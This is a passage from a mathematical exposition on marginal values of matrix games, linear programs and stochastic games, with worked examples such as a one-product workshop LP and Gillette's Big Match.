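In the running example, with 1 subtracted from every payoff, both columns must also go to level 1, because x₃ must be 0. Column 1 then has coefficient 6x₁, which is largest at (1, 0, 0), and column 2 has 2x₂, which is largest at (0, 1, 0). Both maxima are positive, so the answer is yes. The average of these two strategies, (½, ½, 0), pays 1 + 3ε in column 1 and 1 + ε in column 2, so it is safe, although (¼, ¾, 0) would guarantee more.

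Each of the m columns can go up at most K + 1 levels, and the algorithm solves at most m LPs between two increases. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore bound the total at (K + 1)m² LPs, or 200 for a 10 × 10 game that changes linearly. The coefficients of these LPs are the original payoffs, with no tiny ε, so this test needs less numerical precision than the sign test, although the sign test solves only one game.

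### Changes that are not polynomials

Finding a safe ε depends on the payoffs being polynomials. For example, a game with a single cell could have payoff ε²·sin(1/ε) for ε > 0 and 0 at ε = 0. Its marginal value is 0, because dividing the payoff by ε gives ε·sin(1/ε), which tends to 0 as ε does. But the payoff changes sign infinitely often as ε falls to 0, so the game is not value-positive, and testing a single ε, however small, cannot show this.

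The search for a fixed strategy also works for some other kinds of change, provided the powers of ε can be replaced by a finite list of functions, each of which becomes negligible compared with the one before it as ε falls to 0. One such list is 1, √ε, ε. The search uses only the order of the terms and the signs of their coefficients, so it can work even when no finite marginal value exists. For example, if the payoff in a single-cell game rises by √ε, the change in value divided by ε is 1/√ε, which grows without limit.

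## Does the method carry over to linear programs and stochastic games?

Mills's method carries over to linear programs whose sets of optimal solutions are bounded. It also carries over to stochastic games, in which play moves between states, but its running time then grows exponentially with the number of states.

The same approach works for both linear programs and stochastic games. We write down a matrix game that contains a guess z for the number we want and has value 0 when the guess is correct. As the data change, the correct z changes with them, and the value of the game at that z stays 0. Mills's formula then gives an equation for the rate at which z changes.

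### Turning an LP into a game

We already know how to write a matrix game as an LP. In 1951 Dantzig went the other way, starting from an LP that maximises cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, and its dual, which minimises bᵀy subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0. He combined the data of both in one payoff table:

| | y | x | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | A | −b |
| x | −Aᵀ | 0 | c |
| t | bᵀ | −cᵀ | 0 |

Each player has one action for each constraint, one for each variable and one more. The payoff matrix is skew-symmetric, so the value is 0. Let (y, x, t) be the column player's probabilities on these actions in an optimal strategy. Every row's payoff against this strategy is at most 0, so Ax ≤ bt, Aᵀy ≥ ct and bᵀy ≤ cᵀx. If t > 0, then x/t and y/t are feasible for the LP and its dual, and both are optimal by weak duality.

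Dantzig's argument does not cover the case t = 0. Suppose we maximise x₁ subject to x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≤ 1, and a second variable x₂ ≥ 0 appears in neither the constraints nor the objective. In Dantzig's table, the row and column for x₂ are all zeros. Always playing x₂ is therefore optimal, but this strategy has t = 0 and gives no information about x₁.

Ilan Adler closed the gap in 2013. Von Stengel closes it by adding one row, whose entries are 1 in every column except t, where the entry is −M. To keep his loss at 0, the column player must then play t with probability at least 1/(M + 1). M must be large enough that this row does not rule out every solution of the LP. In the small example, von Stengel's formula gives M = 601, and in general M has polynomially many digits. If the LP or its dual is infeasible, the value of the game is positive, and the row player's optimal strategy proves the infeasibility.

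In these games, each player's strategy mixes variables of the LP with variables of its dual. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani, 2024) separates them when all entries of b and c are positive. It divides each entry of A by the corresponding entries of b and c and uses the result as the payoff table. If the value of this game is positive, the LP's optimum is 1 divided by that value. The column player's strategy gives a solution of the LP, and the row player's gives a solution of the dual.

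For example, a workshop earns 2 per chair, each chair takes 4 hours, and 8 hours are available. The LP maximises 2x subject to 4x ≤ 8, and its optimum is 4. The game has a single cell with payoff 4/(8 · 2) = ¼.

The marginal value of these LPs follows from the marginal value of the game. If all three numbers in the workshop rise by ε, the payoff becomes (4 + ε)/((8 + ε)(2 + ε)), which falls at rate 3/32 at ε = 0. The optimum is the reciprocal of the payoff, so it rises at rate (3/32)/(¼)² = 1.5.

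### The marginal value of an LP

For a general LP, let A, b and c change to A + εA′, b + εb′ and c + εc′. If the set of optimal solutions x and the set of optimal dual solutions y are both bounded, the marginal value is

max over optimal x of min over optimal y of c′ᵀx + b′ᵀy − yᵀA′x.

In the workshop, x = 2 and y = ½, so the rate is 2 + ½ − 1 = 1.5. The higher price adds 2, the extra hour adds ½, and the slower work subtracts 1.

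We can derive this from Mills's formula for games. Let V be the optimum of the LP, and consider the game

| | y | s |
|---|---|---|
| x | −Aᵀ | c |
| t | bᵀ | −z |

in which the row player chooses (x, t) and the column player chooses (y, s). The row player guarantees at least 0 if Ax ≤ bt and cᵀx ≥ zt. When t is positive, this means that x/t is a feasible solution of the LP worth at least z. In the same way, the column player holds her to 0 when y/s is a dual solution worth at most z. When z = V, both can do so, and the value is 0.

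Let z follow the optimum V(ε) as the data change. The value stays 0, so its rate of change is 0. Let V′ be the rate of change of the optimum. Mills's formula says that

0 = max over optimal (x, t) of min over optimal (y, s) of st · (c′ᵀx* + b′ᵀy* − y*ᵀA′x* − V′),

where x* = x/t and y* = y/s are optimal solutions of the LP and its dual. If s and t are always positive, the factor st doesn't affect the sign, so the max-min of the bracket must also be 0. This is the formula above.

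The argument assumes that V′ exists. In *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) explain why the optimum is piecewise a ratio of polynomials when the matrix changes linearly. When the optimal sets are bounded, the optimum is also continuous at ε = 0, so the ratio has a finite slope there.

The boundedness condition ensures that s and t are positive. An optimal strategy with t = 0 has Ax ≤ 0 and cᵀx ≥ 0, so adding any positive multiple of x to an optimal solution gives another optimal solution. Such a strategy exists exactly when the set of optimal solutions is unbounded. In that case Dantzig's game also has an optimal strategy with t = 0. We can test the condition by looking for a dual point that satisfies every inequality strictly, including y ≥ 0. For a feasible LP, such a point exists exactly when the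 set of optimal x is non-empty and bounded.

The optimal sets of a matrix game are always bounded, so Mills's formula for games needs no extra condition.

As with games, duality turns the max-min into a single LP once V is known:

maximise c′ᵀx + cᵀσ − Vθ

subject to Ax ≤ b, cᵀx ≥ V, A′x + Aσ ≤ b′ + θb, and x, σ, θ ≥ 0.

Up to terms of order ε², the plan (x + εσ)/(1 + εθ) meets the changed constraints and earns V plus ε times the optimum of this LP. In the workshop, one solution is x = 2, σ = 0 and θ = ⅛. The resulting plan, 2/(1 + ε/8), meets the changed constraint exactly. At ε = 0.1 it earns 4.1481, and the true optimum is 4.1488.

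### Ties and changes in the matrix

If the LP and its dual each have only one optimal solution, raising the matrix entry in row i and column j lowers the maximum at rate yᵢxⱼ. De Wolf and Smeers (2021), in *Generalized derivatives of the optimal value of a linear program*, credit this result to Robert Freund and study the case of several optimal solutions. In their example, x₁ + x₂ is minimised subject to ax₁ + x₂ = 1 and x ≥ 0. The minimum is 1 for a ≤ 1 and 1/a for a ≥ 1, so as a function of a it has a kink at a = 1 and is neither convex nor concave.

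De Wolf and Smeers describe the set of all slopes between those of nearby smooth points, which in this example is the interval from −1 to 0. The marginal value gives the slope in each direction. For a minimisation problem, its formula is a min-max. Here the dual solution is 1, and every mixture of the two variables is optimal. Raising a therefore changes the minimum at a rate of −1, the smallest value of −x₁, and lowering a changes it at a rate of 0, the smallest value of x₁.

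*Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis* (2023) measures an LP's sensitivity by the largest rate at which its optimal value can change when the data move within given bounds. If each of the three numbers in the workshop may move up or down by at most ε, the optimum changes fastest with a higher price, more hours and faster work. It then rises at rate 2 + ½ + 1 = 3.5.

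Changes to the matrix are the general case, because any change of b and c can be moved into the matrix using one variable fixed at 1 and another that carries the change in the objective (Derval, Ernst and colleagues, 2024, *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix*). The paper also explains that matrix changes are hard to follow over a whole range of ε because the usual formulas, which update the inverse of a matrix, hold only until a different set of variables becomes optimal. The simplest formulas handle a change of rank 1. In the paper's applications, the rank ranged from 3 to 1,430, with a median of 25, because one uncertain number, such as the efficiency of a machine, appeared once for every time period.

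The LP for the marginal value doesn't need an inverse and works for A′ of any rank. But it gives only the slope at ε = 0, while Derval and colleagues compute bounds on the optimum over an interval.

### How an LP's optimum can jump

The LP that exposed the gap in Dantzig's proof also shows what goes wrong with unbounded sets. Let x₂ now appear in the first constraint with a small coefficient:

maximise x₁ subject to x₁ ≤ εx₂, x₁ ≤ 1, and x ≥ 0.

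At ε = 0 the optimum is 0, and x₂ can be any non-negative number. For every ε > 0 the optimum is 1, because x₂ = 1/ε allows x₁ = 1. The optimum therefore jumps at ε = 0 and has no finite rate of change there. The formula gives an infinite rate, which at least indicates a problem.

With one more variable, the warning disappears:

maximise x₁ subject to x₁ ≤ εx₂, x₂ ≤ εx₃, x₁ ≤ 1, and x ≥ 0.

For ε > 0 the optimum is again 1, with x₂ = 1/ε and x₃ = 1/ε². At ε = 0 the optimal primal solutions have x₁ = x₂ = 0 and any x₃ ≥ 0, and the optimal dual solutions have y₁ ≥ 1, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₃ = 0. The formula reduces to the max-min of y₂x₃, which is 0 because the minimiser can choose y₂ = 0. The formula therefore gives a rate of 0, even though the optimum jumps from 0 to 1 when ε becomes positive.

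De Wolf and Smeers cite a result of James Renegar that helps explain this. If an LP has an unbounded set of optimal solutions, arbitrarily small changes in the matrix can leave it without a finite optimum. In the first example, changing the second constraint to x₁ ≤ 1 + εx₂ has this effect, since x₁ can then grow without limit.

The optimum can also jump when variables must be whole numbers. If x must be a whole number and x ≤ 1 − ε, the maximum of x drops from 1 to 0 as soon as ε is positive. *Marginal values in mixed integer programming* (1989) credits Mills with the formulas for linear programs, extends them to problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, and identifies where the optimum jumps.

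### Games that move between states

In a stochastic game, the players play a matrix game at every stage, and their actions determine both the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Both players know the current state. With a discount rate λ between 0 and 1, the payoff at stage m has weight λ(1 − λ)ᵐ⁻¹, and the weights add up to 1. Shapley proved in 1953 that such a game has a value and that both players have optimal stationary strategies, in which the probabilities of the actions depend only on the current state.

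The Big Match, introduced by Gillette in 1957, is a small example. The row player chooses T or B, and the column player chooses L or R:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
| B | 0, then play again | 1, then play again |

Suppose both players repeat the same actions at every stage. Let g be the payoff at a stage, q the probability that the game then moves to a state with a constant payoff, and w that constant payoff. The total discounted payoff u satisfies u = λg + (1 − λ)(qw + (1 − q)u), so

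u = (λg + (1 − λ)qw) / (λ + (1 − λ)q).

The numerators for the four cells form a table Δᵏ with rows (1, 0) and (0, λ), and the denominators form a table Δ⁰ with rows (1, 1) and (λ, λ).

An optimal strategy for the game whose payoffs are the ratios need not be optimal when played at every stage of the stochastic game. Here the ratio game has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its value is ½ and its optimal strategy is (½, ½). But if the row player mixes T and B equally at every stage and the column player always plays R, the first T ends the game at 0. She then gets only λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.0099 for λ = 0.01. Mixing at every stage averages the numerators and the denominators separately, which is different from averaging the ratios.

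Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, solve this problem with the matrix game W(z) = Δᵏ − zΔ⁰. The value v of the stochastic game is the unique z at which W(z) has value 0. In the Big Match,

| W(z) | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 − z | −z |
| B | −λz | λ(1 − z) |

At z = ½ this game has value 0, so v = ½ for every λ. The row player's optimal strategy is to play T with probability λ/(1 + λ), which guarantees ½ in the stochastic game.

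With several states, the matrices need one row for each pure stationary strategy of the row player, which fixes an action in each state, and one column for each such strategy of the column player. Each pair of strategies determines a matrix Q of transition probabilities and a vector g of payoffs, one for each state. Let I be the identity matrix and k the starting state. The corresponding entry of Δ⁰ is det(I − (1 − λ)Q), and the entry of Δᵏ is the determinant of the same matrix with column k replaced by λg. By Cramer's rule, the entry of Δᵏ divided by the entry of Δ⁰ is the discounted payoff. (In the Big Match, the determinants contain an extra factor λ², which does not affect the sign of the value.) All entries of Δ⁰ are positive, so raising z lowers every entry of W(z), and only one z can give the value 0.

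### The marginal value of a stochastic game

Attia and colleagues allow the payoffs, the transition probabilities and the discount rate to change at the same time. Let ∂Δᵏ and ∂Δ⁰ be the rates at which the entries of the two matrices start to change. Their first theorem says that the marginal value is the unique z for which the game

∂Δᵏ − v∂Δ⁰ − zΔ⁰

has value 0 when both players may use only strategies that are optimal in W(v).

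One of their two proofs is the argument we used for LPs. If v changes along with the data, the game Δᵏ − vΔ⁰ has value 0 before and after the change, so Mills's formula must give 0 for the rate of change of its value. For stochastic games the argument needs no condition on the optimal sets, because v appears in every cell with a positive coefficient. In the LP's game, z appears in only one cell, which the players might avoid.

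In the Big Match, W(½) has unique optimal strategies, (λ/(1 + λ), 1/(1 + λ)) and (½, ½). Suppose the payoff for B and R rises by ε. Then ∂Δᵏ has λ in that cell and 0 elsewhere, and ∂Δ⁰ is 0. With these strategies, the expected payoff in ∂Δᵏ is λ/(2(1 + λ)) and in Δ⁰ it is 2λ/(1 + λ). The marginal value is the ratio, ¼. Other changes work the same way:

| Change in the Big Match | Marginal value |
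|---|---|
| Payoff for B and R rises by ε | ¼ |
| T and L end the game only with probability 1 − ε | −(1 − λ)/8 |
| Discount rate rises by ε | 0 |

If only the payoffs change, the marginal value is the value of the stochastic game with the new payoffs g′ when both players must use stationary strategies that were optimal before the change. Rosenberg and Sorin had already found this simpler version.

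### Finding the rate by bisection

Because z multiplies a matrix in the restricted game, a single LP does not usually give it. Attia and colleagues search for it instead:

1. Compute v, and find a number C such that the marginal value lies between −C and C.
2. Take the midpoint z of the interval and compute D(z), the value of the restricted game at z.
3. If D(z) is positive, the marginal value is above z, and if it is negative, the marginal value is below z. Keep the correct half and repeat step 2.

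The search works because D(z) falls strictly as z rises. For the bound, let G be the largest payoff in absolute value and G′ the largest change in a payoff. Let P′ be the largest total change in the transition probabilities of any cell, and λ′ the change in the discount rate, all per unit of ε. Then

C = G′ + P′G(1 − λ)/λ + 2|λ′|G/λ

is large enough. When the payoff for B and R rises, C = 1, and D(z) is a positive multiple of 1 − 4z. The search tries 0, where D is positive, then ½, where it is negative, and then hits ¼ exactly.

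Usually the search only narrows the interval. With C = 1, 20 halvings give an error below one millionth. For the change in the probability of ending the game, C is 198 when λ = 0.01. This is 1,600 times the true rate, but the search needs only eight more halvings. Attia and colleagues state a running time polynomial in 1/δ, where δ is the allowed error, but the number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

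Computing each D(z) requires solving one marginal-value LP, with Δᵏ − vΔ⁰ as M and ∂Δᵏ − v∂Δ⁰ − zΔ⁰ as N. The value v may be irrational even if all the data are rational, but it is always algebraic, so Beling's polynomial-time method for LPs with algebraic numbers applies. The degree of v is at most the number of rows or columns of Δᵏ, whichever is smaller.

### The cost of many states

The problem is the size of the matrices. If the row player has 2 actions in each of 20 states, she has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pure stationary strategies, so Δᵏ has that many rows. If the column player also has 2 actions per state, each matrix has about 10¹² entries. Describing the game itself takes only 1,680 numbers, since each of its 80 cells has one payoff and 20 transition probabilities.

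The running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the matrices but exponential in the number of states. It is polynomial when the number of states is fixed. In absorbing games, where play can leave only one state, the matrices are no larger than the payoff table.

As with matrix games, a faster method for computing marginal values would also compute values faster, because the marginal value is itself the value of a game when all payoffs start at 0. Attia and Oliu-Barton described computing the value of a stochastic game in polynomial time as a famous open problem.

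Attia and colleagues asked whether the marginal values of discounted games with rational data are algebraic and, if so, of what degree. These values are algebraic, because polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients define the value of the changed game, and therefore also its rate of change.

We can also show that the marginal value has algebraic degree at most d², where d is the smaller dimension of Δᵏ. At a corner of the marginal-value LP, D(z) is a ratio of two determinants in which z appears in at most d rows or d columns. The marginal value is therefore a root of a polynomial of degree at most d whose coefficients come from the data and v. Since v also has degree at most d, the bound follows.

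In 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee proved that the undiscounted values of m × m absorbing games with rational data are exactly the real algebraic numbers of degree at most m. For each such number α, their tables A and Q, for which A − αQ has value 0, also give a discounted game with value α if λ is small enough. If we start with zero payoffs and perturb them by the payoffs of this game, the marginal value is α. So the largest possible degree of the marginal value for m × m absorbing games is between m and m².

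### When the order of two limits matters

As λ falls to 0, the players become more patient, and the discounted values converge to the undiscounted value, the game's long-run value. But Attia and colleagues show that the marginal value of the undiscounted game need not be the limit of the discounted marginal values.

We can read their example as a choice of jobs. A worker earns 1 a day. She can give up one day's pay to move for good to a job that pays 1 + ε. There is no opponent. If she stays, her discounted income is 1, and if she moves, it is (1 − λ)(1 + ε). So she moves only if ε is at least λ/(1 − λ), and

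- for any fixed λ > 0, a small enough raise changes nothing, so the marginal value is 0, and its limit as λ falls to 0 is also 0;
- if λ falls to 0 first, the lost day doesn't matter, the value is 1 + ε, and the marginal value is 1.

The useful rate depends on whether the raise or λ is smaller. With λ = 0.01, she ignores a raise of 0.5%, so 0 is the right rate. A raise of 5% increases her discounted income from 1 to 1.0395, so the rate of 1 gives a much better estimate.

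The two orders agree when there is only one state, and when neither player has a choice and only the payoffs change. They also agree in the Big Match for the changes that Attia and colleagues consider. Their paper leaves open exactly when the orders agree in general.

### A formula without discounting

For the undiscounted game, Attia and colleagues do not change the discount rate. Elon Kohlberg had found a game whose value at discount rate λ is about 1 − √λ, so the value falls infinitely fast as λ increases from 0.

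For changes in payoffs and transition probabilities, let v(ε) be the undiscounted value, and let P(ε, z) be a polynomial with P(ε, v(ε)) = 0 for all small ε > 0. The marginal value is then

−(∂P/∂ε) / (∂P/∂z), evaluated at ε = 0 and z = v(0),

provided that v(ε) is continuous at 0 and that the denominator isn't 0.

The undiscounted value can be discontinuous when the change makes a new move between states possible. Suppose the payoff in one state is always 0, and the change adds a probability ε per stage of moving to a state where it is always 1. The undiscounted value jumps from 0 to 1, since the move is certain to happen eventually. With discounting, the marginal value is (1 − λ)/λ, which is finite but grows without limit as λ falls to 0. If the change creates no new moves between different states, the undiscounted value is continuous, and the discounted marginal values stay bounded and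 converge.

To find P, Attia and colleagues add a small discount rate and take the determinants of all square submatrices of W(z). From each determinant they keep only the coefficient of the lowest power of the discount rate. One of these finitely many polynomials can serve as P. In the Big Match with a higher payoff for B and R, the whole matrix gives P = 1 + ε − (2 + ε)z. At ε = 0 and z = ½, the derivatives with respect to ε and z are ½ and −2, so the marginal value is ¼, as in the discounted game.

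Picking the right polynomial is easy if, for all small ε and λ, each player has a unique optimal stationary strategy, the actions these strategies use do not change, and both players use the same number of actions. Otherwise it may be hard. The denominator can also be 0 in cases where another polynomial would work. In a four-state game by Bewley and Kohlberg, the determinant is the square of a simpler polynomial p, so its derivative is 0 at the value. Using p in place of P gives the answer. Attia and colleagues do not know whether a suitable factor always exists.
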